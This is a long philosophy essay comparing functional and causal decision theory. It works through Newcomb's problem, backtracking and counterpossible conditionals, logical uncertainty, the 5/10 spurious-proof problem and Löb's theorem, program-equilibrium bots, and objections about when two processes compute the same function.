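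Soares has a practical reason for speaking this way. He imagines playing a stag hunt with Carlsmith, a game in which two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Both men might do the same short calculation and make the same choice. But if each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, their drawings would not match, because drawing involves everything that makes them different people. They share a small piece of reasoning, and only the choices it settles are correlated. Likewise, a predictor may be able to foresee that someone will take one box but not what she would doodle.

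Carlsmith replies that he can still imagine feeling some control over the other player, but that the dispute would soon become a debate about the best way to talk. That seems right, because both sides agree about what the twins will do, that no signal passes between them, and which button to press. Their disagreement is verbal, but they disagree substantively with a causal theorist, who would press the other button.

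### What "if I took one box" means

The strongest argument against influence is that nothing the agent does now affects what is in the box. Suppose the box is empty. Schwarz says that, by the normal rules of English, if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. On this reading, "if I took one box, it would be full" is false. If the box is full, the sentence is true, but so is "if I took both boxes, it would be full". Either way, she has no reason to leave the $1,000.

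The sentence can also be read as what philosophers call a backtracking conditional, in which the speaker supposes something about the present and works out what past would explain it. For example, someone looking at a wet street might say, "If the street were dry, it wouldn't have rained last night." Read this way, if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the box would be full.

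Schwarz credits Terence Horgan, who discussed this reading in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), with pointing it out. *The philosopher's paradox* lists Horgan among the defenders of one-boxing. Schwarz accepts that the reading may be available when the predictor is highly reliable, but he thinks the ordinary reading is much more natural when she is less reliable.

People do not backtrack when they think about interventions. Nobody says, "If I dried the street with a towel, it wouldn't have rained last night." Causal theorists could say that choosing is like using the towel. But backtracking is still legitimate English. *Backtracking Counterfactuals Revisited* (Khoo 2018) argues that a counterfactual ranges over a restricted set of possible histories, which context helps to determine. If so, the agent's sentence is true on one reading and may be false on the other, and she only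 needs to make clear which she means. English usage does not settle which reading she should use when choosing.

Schwarz's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes have their agent ask what would happen if she did A, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended A. If they mean the first, he says, then FDT is a version of CDT. Several leading causal theorists already define an act's expected utility by what would be the case if the agent performed it, so Yudkowsky and Soares would only be adding an unusual opinion about which conditionals are true. They would also need to argue for that opinion, and the fact that one-boxers earn more in the long run is not evidence about what an English sentence means.

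The first supposition also doesn't fit some of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. An FDT agent values refusing to pay a blackmailer partly because, if FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably never approach her. In that scenario she never refuses anyone. But "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true in English, so a scenario in which she doesn't refuse cannot be what would happen if she did. Schwarz therefore advises Yudkowsky and Soares to use only the second supposition and drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed a given act.

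This advice seems sound, and following it would not damage the theory, because FDT's formula already intervenes on the output of the decision function and not on the act. But its defenders could no longer make the persuasive claim that "if you take one box, you will get a million" is a plain fact that causal theorists have overlooked. They would have to argue that an agent should be guided by what would be true if FDT recommended an act, even where this differs from what would happen if she performed it.

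### Does taking both boxes dominate?

The dominance argument for two-boxing starts from a table of payoffs:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, so the agent seems to have reason to take both even if she doesn't know which column she is in.

Dominance reasoning is safe only if the possible states do not depend on the choice. A student who decides not to study because she will have had more fun whether she passes or fails is making a mistake, since whether she passes depends on whether she studies. The two-boxer must therefore also assume that the contents of box B do not depend on her choice in any way that matters. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, describes a common view that one should take one box if the prediction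 depends counterfactually on the choice, and that dominance favours taking both if it does not. John Martin Fischer had argued that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance, an argument Carlson calls ingenious but unsuccessful.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that every decision theory has its own notion of dominance. A causal theorist compares acts while holding fixed everything the acts do not cause. An FDT agent holds fixed the link between her decision function and the prediction, and when she does, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the causal method to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Soares similarly argues that two of the four cells in the table for the twin prisoner's dilemma cannot occur, and that mutual cooperation is clearly the better of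 the two that can.

They are right that dominance gives CDT no independent support, since the argument assumes that only causal dependence matters. The supposed symmetry between the theories is less convincing. The "dominance" they attribute to EDT just means higher expected utility, which is not the word's usual meaning. FDT also has no strict dominance argument for one-boxing when the predictor errs 1% of the time, because when she errs, a one-boxer gets nothing and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000. One-boxing is therefore better only on average, whereas the causal dominance argument needs no probabilities.

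Schwarz also rejects the comparison with the broken calculator. He says that when a causal theorist considers taking one box, she imagines that her decision function returns "one box" too, but not that the predictor foresaw it. What she imagines is possible if the predictor is sometimes wrong, but it contradicts the description of the problem if the predictor is perfect by stipulation.

Soares thinks the case of a perfect predictor can't be avoided. He says he has jotted down what looks like a proof that anyone who disagrees with theories like his must disagree about perfect predictors. The idea is to split a problem into the case where the predictor is accurate and the case where she isn't, decide what to do in each, and combine the answers. A causal theorist can object to this split. Once the prediction has been made, Carl's choice determines whether it is accurate, so he cannot treat its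 accuracy as settled independently of what he does. He could accept a split between predictors who model him perfectly and those who merely guess, because he has no effect on which kind he has met, but he would then have to defend taking both boxes against a perfect predictor.

Levinstein and Soares's case Death on Olympus makes this kind of defence uncomfortable. Death tells Carl that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted perfectly where Carl will be. Carl can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he avoids Death, he will live forever, which he values at $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he will talk to the gods, which he values at $1,501.

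| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Carl stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Carl climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus pays less than either city in every column, so causal dominance rules it out. But Death will be wherever Carl goes, so he can get only $0 in either city or $500 on Olympus. Fiona climbs the mountain, which Levinstein and Soares say is irrational on every standard version of CDT. A determined two-boxer could still insist that a climber who meets Death on Olympus would have done better in either city. This is harder to believe than her claim that one-boxers would have gained $1,000 by taking both boxes, because everyone knows that nobody ever escapes Death by following her advice.

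### Does Carl control his own act?

Critics may say that Fiona is deluded about causes because she acts as if she could control a mathematical function and events in her past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she is no more deluded than Carl. If Carl lives in a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature allow him only one act, yet he chooses by imagining that he does other things, and causal theorists see nothing wrong with that. Fiona's decision function likewise has only one output for a given input, and she chooses by imagining that it has others. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to her controlling her function would also apply to Carl controlling his act.

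This answers the objection that nobody can control the prediction because it is already fixed. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past, and still treats people as choosing among available acts. If being fixed ruled out control, nobody in a deterministic world would control what they eat for lunch tomorrow.

Determinism also creates a problem for CDT. CDT tells an agent to hold fixed whatever she cannot causally affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. But as Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, if the laws are deterministic, they and the past together logically settle what she will do. If she holds both fixed and imagines acting differently, she imagines a contradiction. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, notes that standard theories of counterfactuals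 must therefore deny that, if she had acted differently, the laws would still have held, or deny that the universe would have started in the same way. Gallow proposes a theory that keeps both claims, but Schwarz says in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* that he is not convinced.

According to *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, the philosopher Cian Dorr argues persuasively that, if the world is deterministic, a different present would have meant a different past. A causal theorist who agrees with Dorr can hardly object to FDT on the grounds that no past event could depend on a present choice. But she can still say that some undetectable detail of the early universe would have been different while the predictor's note would have been the same, whereas Fiona needs the note to be different.

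The parity argument is weaker against critics who object to something other than fixity. Many philosophers think that people control their acts, even in a deterministic world, when those acts result from their own deliberation. Carl's hand moves because he deliberated, but the money is in the box because the predictor deliberated, and the predictor finished before Carl started. Someone who thinks control requires causation therefore has a principled reason to say that Carl controls his hand but Fiona doesn't control the box. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that this critic assumes only causal control matters when choosing. But then the parity argument has shown only that Fiona isn't obviously deluded, not that she should be guided by the dependence she sees.

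The two suppositions also differ in kind, because Carl's alternative act conflicts only with the past and the laws of nature taken together, while a different output from Fiona's function conflicts with mathematics.

### Doing without the disputed words

The dispute cannot be entirely verbal, because the two sides would still disagree about how many boxes to take if they stopped using the words "control" and "would". They would disagree even though they accept that no signal reaches the predictor, that the box already has its contents, and that nearly everyone who takes only that box finds a million dollars in it.

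*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to show that the two-boxer, at least, cannot do without a "would". Once she has decided to take both boxes, she expects to get only about $1,000. The essay argues that the only aim she could cite to justify her choice is to get more than she would get by taking one box, and that this aim does not intelligibly justify it. But people often have aims like this, as when a shopper uses a coupon to pay less than she would without it. The two-boxer's aim therefore makes sense, though it is still disputed whether the comparison with one-boxing is the one that should guide her.

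*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls counterfactuals "notoriously difficult to interpret" and proposes basing decision theory instead on structural equations, which specify how the value of each variable depends on others. This would avoid much of the argument over what counterfactual sentences mean. But causal and functional decision theorists would still disagree about whether to represent the agent's choice as a physical act or as the output of a function that the predictor has also computed.

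## Does it make sense to suppose that a mathematical function gave another output?

When Fiona considers taking both boxes, she supposes that her decision function returns "both boxes", even though, as a matter of mathematics, it returns "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this supposition is true in no possible world. They say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

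The problem also arises in ordinary cases. An FDT agent's function returns only one of her options, so whenever she compares two, she has to use a counterpossible to evaluate at least one of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way around this. Fiona could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, one that does return "both boxes". This is possible, since people can use different functions. But the predictor studied the function Fiona actually uses. If she imagines replacing it while the prediction stays the same, she reasons as Carl does. If she wants the prediction to change too, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function expects it to behave like the substitute. An accurate predictor would expect that only if the real function had a different output, so she is again supposing something impossible.

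### Which piece of arithmetic gives way?

It is hard to say what someone supposes when she supposes that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog essay on FDT, lists five readings. On one reading, everything else in arithmetic stays the same, and subtracting 1048 from both sides shows that 6288 is not equal to itself. On another, addition works normally except for this pair of numbers, so (6288 + 1047) + 1 is still 7336 but 6288 + (1047 + 1) is not. On the other three, the plus sign stands for subtraction, "1048" names some other number, or the digits to the right of the equals sign are in base 16. These three only change the notation, so FDT's defenders presumably do not have them in mind.

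The same ambiguity arises for Fiona. If FDT returned "both boxes", it might be a different procedure throughout, or the same procedure with a single exception for Newcomb's problem. The advice she gets depends on the reading, because a predictor who foresees her choice by thinking about FDT's general principles would notice a different procedure but could easily miss a single exception.

Schwarz raises a related worry. Suppose that FDT returns one act in Newcomb's problem and another in some unrelated problem. When Fiona supposes a different output in the first, does she hold the second fixed? If she doesn't, she may take one box because of the benefits of acting differently in the other problem. FDT's formula allows her to hold it fixed, because her graph has a separate node for each input. But whoever draws the graph still has to decide whether arrows connect those nodes.

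Schwarz also points out that philosophers understand suppositions about particular events, such as a match being struck at noon, much better than general ones. The supposition that FDT returns "both boxes" in this problem is general, because it covers every agent who has ever followed FDT rather than an event at a particular time and place. Schwarz thinks we lack good models for such suppositions, even when what they suppose is possible.

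### From a contradiction, anything follows

Mathematicians seem to reason from impossible suppositions. To show there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together, add one, and derive a prime larger than the largest. They are willing to say that anything they can derive from the supposition would be the case, even a contradiction. When they reach a contradiction, they usually stop and reject the supposition.

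If Fiona reasons like this, Schwarz says, FDT is "doomed". It is a mathematical truth that her function returns "one box", so supposing that it returns "both boxes" gives her a contradiction. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. Let S be "the function returns 'one box'" and let T be any claim. From S she can infer "S or T". Her supposition also gives her "not S", so she can infer T. She can therefore derive that if she took both boxes, box B would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square, so she can't assign a value to taking both boxes.

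Some philosophers, known as vacuists, think that every counterpossible is true simply because its "if" part is impossible. David Lewis's account of counterfactuals has this result, and Timothy Williamson defends vacuism partly because it preserves a strong logic. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates what is odd about the view with Thomas Hobbes's attempt to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false, but vacuists count both as true.

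Vacuism would be very bad for a version of FDT that relies on the truth of counterfactuals about impossible outputs. "If FDT returned 'both boxes', Fiona would get a million dollars" would be true, and so would "If FDT returned 'both boxes', Fiona would get nothing". Only the conditional about FDT's actual output would be informative, so Fiona would have one meaningful value and nothing to compare it with.

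But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need these sentences to be true. They describe the agent's imagined scenarios as tools, like "notes on scratch paper", that need not correspond to any real possible world. A vacuist could let Fiona write down whatever she finds useful. This answers the objection that her conditionals are all trivially true, but it doesn't determine what she should write.

Other philosophers hold that some counterpossibles are false. Daniel Nolan's approach, as Huang and Wen describe it, adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and treats every possible world as more similar to the actual world than any impossible world is. We evaluate a counterpossible by looking at suitable impossible worlds. This approach seems to suit FDT much better, because "if FDT returned 'both boxes', box B would probably be empty" can be true while "if FDT returned 'both boxes', box B would contain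 a round square" is false.

Impossible worlds pose a difficulty because they don't have to obey any rules. In Huang and Wen's system, a world that breaks classical logic can make "A" true and "A or B" false, because the model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately. So the logic allows the worlds that FDT needs, but it also allows worlds in which two-boxers find impossible objects such as round squares. The model's selection function determines which worlds count for a given supposition, and someone has to supply that function, just as someone has to supply Fiona's graph.

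Huang and Wen's own innovation is a middle layer of worlds that are impossible but still obey logic. For example, gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can suppose that it had atomic number 50 and go on reasoning by ordinary logic. It would help FDT if Fiona's supposition belonged in this layer, but she would still have to say which law of arithmetic fails. Logic and arithmetic together settle what her function returns, so a world that obeys logic and in which the function returns "both boxes" must break some law of arithmetic. Huang and Wen also prove that their rules of inference capture exactly the arguments that are valid in their models. This is real technical progress, but a set of valid arguments does not give Fiona probabilities.

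*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use the explosion of consequences to help FDT. If the agent can prove that 0 = 1 by supposing one output but not by supposing another, she can rule out the first, and the remaining output is the one FDT actually recommends. The essay concedes that this probably won't work, partly because failing to prove that a supposition is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. A more basic problem is that the test would only reveal what her function returns, whether or not that is a good choice. If her function returned "both boxes", she would find a contradiction in "one box", rule it out, and get $1,000.

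### Can the agent's probabilities stay coherent?

Decision theorists often defend the rule of maximizing expected utility with a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms behaves as if she were maximizing expected utility. This supports the rule without relying on intuitions about cases like Newcomb's problem. The philosopher James Joyce proved a very general representation theorem in 1999, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it covers FDT. They argue that Joyce leaves open how an agent should judge what would happen under each option, and that EDT, CDT and FDT disagree only about this.

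Schwarz doubts that the theorem carries over, because it requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent when she supposes something. When Fiona supposes that her function returns "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since someone unsure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. These axioms imply that her function returns "one box". By the laws of probability, a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so "the function returns 'one box'" should have probability 1. But she has supposed that this claim is false, which gives it probability 0.

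This argument is right about an agent who represents all of her mathematical knowledge in one model, but Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem is much smaller. It has nodes for her function's output, her act, the prediction, the contents of the box and her payoff. When she sets the output to "both boxes", box B becomes very probably empty, and all her probabilities still obey the usual laws. Nothing in the graph contradicts her supposition because the graph doesn't represent why her function has the output it has. So she can stay coherent as long as she leaves out what she knows about how she works. This is fine in a toy problem but more awkward for an agent who understands her own code well, because she has to ignore more of what she knows.

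Another of Schwarz's objections to the claim about Joyce is that the theorem, as he reports it, also assumes that an act takes place under the supposition the agent uses to evaluate it. FDT violates this assumption in blackmail cases, where an agent who would refuse probably never gets a demand to refuse. The small graph doesn't help here. A defender might do better by evaluating policies, because "refuse if blackmailed" can describe an agent whom nobody ever blackmails, but would then need to restate the theorem for policies and check that the proof still works. Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim with an analogy and a long quotation from Joyce, but they don't prove it.

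Schwarz says that a representation theorem is optional, and that lacking one wouldn't matter much if FDT's defenders had not claimed to have one. FDT could be correct without such a theorem, but for now its defenders can't cite Joyce's theorem as support.

### Would the predictor's function change too?

Fiona also has to work out what other functions would have output if hers had given a different output. In the blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), Matthew Adelstein says he thinks this is impossible. The predictor in Newcomb's problem presumably doesn't simulate Fiona exactly, but uses another function that usually gives the same answer. That function's output is also mathematically necessary, so Fiona has to ask whether one necessary fact would have been different if another had been. Adelstein sees no possible basis for an answer. He asks the same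 question about his brother and about a near-perfect copy of himself.

If Adelstein is right, FDT doesn't recommend either taking one box or taking two to Fiona unless the predictor runs her exact function. Without that condition, it gives no answer to Newcomb's problem, which made it famous. He rejects the reply that this is merely an unsolved problem, because the missing account is "the entire engine of the theory".

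His argument is strong, but it goes too far if it implies that one function's dependence on another never has a definite structure. Programmers often write a program that runs a second program and uses the result. To test the first, they may replace the second with a stand-in that always returns a value they choose. Suppose the predictor runs Fiona's function and copies down the answer, making a copying error 1% of the time. If we replace the function's answer with "both boxes", the prediction will be "both boxes" 99% of the time, and we can work this out without knowing what the rest of mathematics would be like.

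Most predictors don't work like this. A good judge of character may foresee Fiona's choice from her essays on decision theory, her tone of voice and what she did last time. No part of the judge's reasoning runs Fiona's function, so there is nothing to replace. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an accurate predictor's mind contains, in effect, a "twin" of the agent. They need this to be true of the judge too, but it is unclear what would make it true. The programmer's method therefore gives FDT definite results in some cases, but far fewer than FDT's defenders claim. Even these results depend on being able to say when a physical process computes a given function, which is a further difficulty.

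### Mathematics that nobody has worked out yet

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Either it or its negation is presumably impossible, but nobody knows which. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions about impossible suppositions, such as how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. In their view, people already do this reasonably well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

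The comparison helps while Fiona is still deliberating, because "my function returns 'both boxes'" is then like an open conjecture. But she understands FDT, so she is almost sure from the start that she will take one box. If she becomes certain, supposing otherwise is more like supposing that there is a largest prime, from which mathematicians derive a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT because an EDT agent can't evaluate an act that she is certain she won't perform, so they can't rely on uncertainty to explain how Fiona evaluates taking both boxes.

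There is now a good theory of mathematical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every provable statement, however hard the proof is to find, so it leaves no room for doubt about a long sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method that a computer could in principle run, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in. The probabilities are like prices in a market where simple programs trade bets on mathematical statements. The prices are good if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To meet this standard, they have to reflect patterns in mathematics well before anyone proves them.

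This shows that someone can rationally be 90% sure of a sum, but not what she should think would follow if a statement she knows to be true were false. In the long run, Garrabrant and colleagues' method assigns probability 0 to the claim that Fermat's last theorem is false. They say its probabilities conditional on such a claim "are not guaranteed to be reasonable", and they leave counterpossibles as an open problem.

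The trouble gets worse when an agent uses these market prices to choose. A bet about what will happen if she performs an act is void if she doesn't perform it. So a trader can bet heavily that some act will turn out terribly. The agent believes the price and avoids the act, so the bet is void and the trader can repeat it the next day. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader who loses no money this way. Since the agent never tries the act, she never learns that it was harmless.

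FDT's defenders can also point out that causal theorists don't fully explain what it is to set a variable from outside. Pearl's "do" operation takes that notion for granted, and people use it successfully without reducing it to anything more basic. It would be unfair to demand a complete analysis from FDT alone. But causes have a direction that mathematical facts seem to lack. Rain wets the sidewalk, and wetting the sidewalk doesn't bring rain, so we know which arrows to cut in a causal graph. 6288 + 1048 = 7336 follows from 6288 + 1047 = 7335, but the second equally follows from the first. If we suppose that one of them were different, logic doesn't determine whether the other would stay the same, as a cause would, or change too, as an effect would.

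In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to add logical links to Pearl's graphs, but they say it isn't clear how to represent such links or how a change should spread through the graph. The case where one program calls another is easier because the order of computation gives the link a direction.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Perhaps the agent could do without a graph by examining her own source code and a description of the world, proving what follows from each act, and choosing the act with the best proven result. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this approach alongside the graphical one in a shorter paper on counterpossibles. It goes wrong even in a very easy decision.

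*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a version in which a computer program can take either $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes. The program knows its own code and spends a long time searching for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to end up with $10. But consider this statement, P: "If the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0."

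1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the program to find.
2. The program then finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can work through these steps too, so it can prove this.
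6. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a mathematical system of the usual kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.
7. So P has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

P is true because the program never takes the $10, so the program hasn't made a logical mistake. But it avoids the $10 only because it has proved that the $10 is worth nothing, and it can prove this only because it avoids the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof.

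*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a LessWrong post, gives a starker example of the same loop. Someone resolves to kill himself if he can prove that he will, and otherwise to drink coffee. By Löb's theorem he can prove that he will kill himself, but that proof gives him no reason to do it.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another forum post, objects that a program built to look for one arbitrary statement isn't trying to maximize anything. This is a fair criticism of the simplest version, so *Embedded Agency* also considers a program that accepts any proof about acts and payoffs and takes whichever act the proof favors. Such a program might do well if it found a genuine proof before a spurious one. But spurious proofs can be short, and they don't get much longer when the world is harder to predict, whereas a genuine proof has to deal with the world's complexity. Adding uncertainty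 doesn't help much either, because a program that assigns 95% probability to facing this choice can make the same mistake within that 95%.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual "if". This seems right. We want to know what would happen if the program took the $10, and "it doesn't take the $10" doesn't answer that question. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes a similar point when it denies that a choice is good just because it was right in the circumstances in which we imagine making it. But even if we accept this diagnosis, we still need an account of the counterfactual "if", which FDT lacks.

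One proposed repair is the "chicken rule", which a commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* explains. Under this rule, the program takes the $10 if it ever proves that it will take the $5. Such a proof would have a false conclusion, so a consistent system can't contain one, and the program can no longer reject the $10 by proving that it won't take it. In a related repair, the agent occasionally tries every act at random, so that she has some evidence about each.

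Random trials work for banknotes, but they give FDT the wrong evidence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees that an agent normally takes one box but can't foresee her rare random slips. When she slips and takes both, box B is still full, so she gets $1,001,000. She learns that taking both boxes pays more, as Carl believed. Random errors can also mislead in simpler cases. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, Eve is choosing between $1 and $100. She believes she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs her brain, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up, so she takes the $1.

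*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests that the program should reason about copies of itself, each built to take a particular act. This also gives the right answer for the two banknotes. But replacing the agent's act while changing nothing else is very close to a causal intervention. A predictor who studied the original program would have made the same prediction whatever the copy was built to do, so the repair seems to reduce to CDT.

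Löb's theorem can also help programs do well. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate, even though mutual defection also looks consistent. If FairBot could prove that its opponent cooperates, it would cooperate, and so would its opponent, which is a copy of it. Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists.

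*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a similar result for programs with limited resources. Its DupocBot looks only for proofs up to a fixed length and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that such programs cooperate with their copies if they search far enough, but he had to assume that the work the proof system needs to check its own proofs grows only in proportion to their length. The 2026 paper gets the same result from a weaker bound that can be proved.

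This work shows that one program's output can depend on another's in a definite, provable way without any signal between them. It is less helpful with FDT's impossible suppositions, because FairBot doesn't use any. It doesn't compute what would happen if it defected, or compare the payoffs of its options. It follows a rule its designers gave it, which doesn't always maximize its payoff. For instance, it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to correct this.

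One could also change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer applies. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form certain sentences about their own beliefs, and it proposes two replacements. A program that reasoned in one of these logics presumably couldn't complete step 6. But the change might also block the proofs that lead FairBot to cooperate, and the program would still need some way to work out the value of taking the $10.

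### Does CDT need impossible suppositions too?

In reply to critics, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Carl also imagines impossibilities, because he imagines a different act without changing the function that controls it. They argue that if both agents imagine impossibilities, we should prefer the one who gets rich.

Schwarz gives the same answer here as he does to the comparison with a broken calculator, which is that Carl imagines his decision function returning "one box" as well. He adds that the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms clearly don't need impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that even Pearl's probably doesn't.

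This rejoinder is correct only if "his decision function" names one specific mathematical function. That function in fact returns "both boxes", so Carl, like Fiona, would be supposing a mathematical falsehood. But the phrase can also mean "whatever function Carl happens to be running". Carl's brain could have been slightly different and run another function, so on this reading he can suppose that his decision function returns "one box" without supposing anything mathematically false. Causal theorists can use this second reading because they don't need the predictor's note to change along with Carl's brain.

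Adelstein adds that even if CDT did involve some impossible suppositions, they would be easier to accept than FDT's, because a CDT agent never has to decide how other functions would differ if its own did. Unless the problem guarantees a perfect predictor or an exact twin, only an FDT agent has to make impossible suppositions.

### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

If Carl can avoid the impossibility this way, perhaps Fiona can too. Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have her suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so the supposition is not a counterpossible. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that should matter.

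Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against swapping decision functions works only if the swap comes after the predictor has studied the agent. Suppose instead that Fiona imagines having been a two-boxer all along. The predictor would then have examined a two-boxer and, by ordinary causation, left box B empty. Fiona therefore takes one box. She doesn't have to suppose that a mathematical function gave another output, and it no longer matters whether the predictor runs her exact function.

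Schwarz's substitute helps Fiona less when she faces a twin. If the twin is a copy of Fiona, then had Fiona been different before the copying, the twin would have been different too. But suppose the twin grew up on the other side of the universe and happens to reason in exactly the same way. Had Fiona been the kind of agent who defects, this twin would have been no different. Fiona would therefore defect, as an updateless CDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to cooperate, and their example of aliens who discover arithmetic independently suggests that they don't think a shared history should matter. So Schwarz's substitute yields a clearer theory than FDT, but one that disagrees with FDT about the distant twin.

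The other obvious way to avoid counterpossibles is to treat the function's output as evidence. Fiona would ask how much money she should expect if she learned that her function returns "one box", and how much if she learned that it returns "both boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares mention this evidential version of FDT in a footnote and say that some of the theory's supporters hope to develop it. They don't use it because it needs probabilities conditional on outputs the function doesn't have, and nobody has defined those.

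Adelstein objects that this evidential version of FDT would be an updateless form of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people much more likely to take both boxes, and a predictor looks only for the gene. If Fiona learned that her function returns "one box", she would think she probably lacks the gene and box B is probably full. So the evidential version recommends taking one box. But FDT is supposed to recommend both boxes here, because the predictor hasn't modeled her reasoning. By the same reasoning, the evidential version would recommend not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, so FDT would lose its main advantage over EDT.

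A defender can resist Adelstein's objection in some cases. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own model of the lesion, everyone runs the same function, and the lesion changes only the desires that go into it. The function's output for a smoker's desires is then the same mathematical fact for everyone. Learning it gives Fiona no evidence about whether she has the lesion, so she still smokes. The objection succeeds if the lesion gives people different functions, because learning her function's output then gives Fiona evidence about whether she has the lesion.

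The defender might next propose that Fiona should count her function's output as evidence about other algorithms, but not about genes and lesions. Adelstein replies with a case in which an algorithm checks whether someone has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. If Fiona learned that her function returns "don't smoke", she would expect that this algorithm had not harmed her, so she would abstain, although abstaining does nothing to protect her. To get the right answer, she needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that goes beyond the correlation between their outputs, and Adelstein doubts that there is one.

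## When do two physical processes compute the same function?

To use FDT, an agent has to know which things in the world depend on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares count an accurate predictor among these things, but not a lesion. Critics doubt that any physical fact distinguishes the predictor from the lesion in this way.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

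If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign machine adds the numbers and reverses the sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact determines which interpretation is correct. If so, even a predictor who simulates Fiona in full runs her algorithm on one interpretation and a different algorithm on another. Under FDT, Fiona should take one box if the predictor runs her algorithm and both boxes if not, but FDT gives her no way to choose between the interpretations.

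A commenter on MacAskill's critique replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns whatever one does into what the other does. If Fiona's simulation answers in French, she can compare the outcome in which she concludes "one box" and it concludes "une boîte" with the outcome in which she concludes "two boxes" and it concludes "deux boîtes". She can ignore how the simulation differs from her in weight, speed and power consumption, because those differences don't matter to the problem.

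This seems right, and the calculators are a poor example for MacAskill's purpose. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 came to 7337 instead of 7336. The ordinary calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337, whether we describe the foreign one as reversing the sign or as using a different notation. FDT requires only that the foreign calculator's display depend on the sum, and it does under both descriptions.

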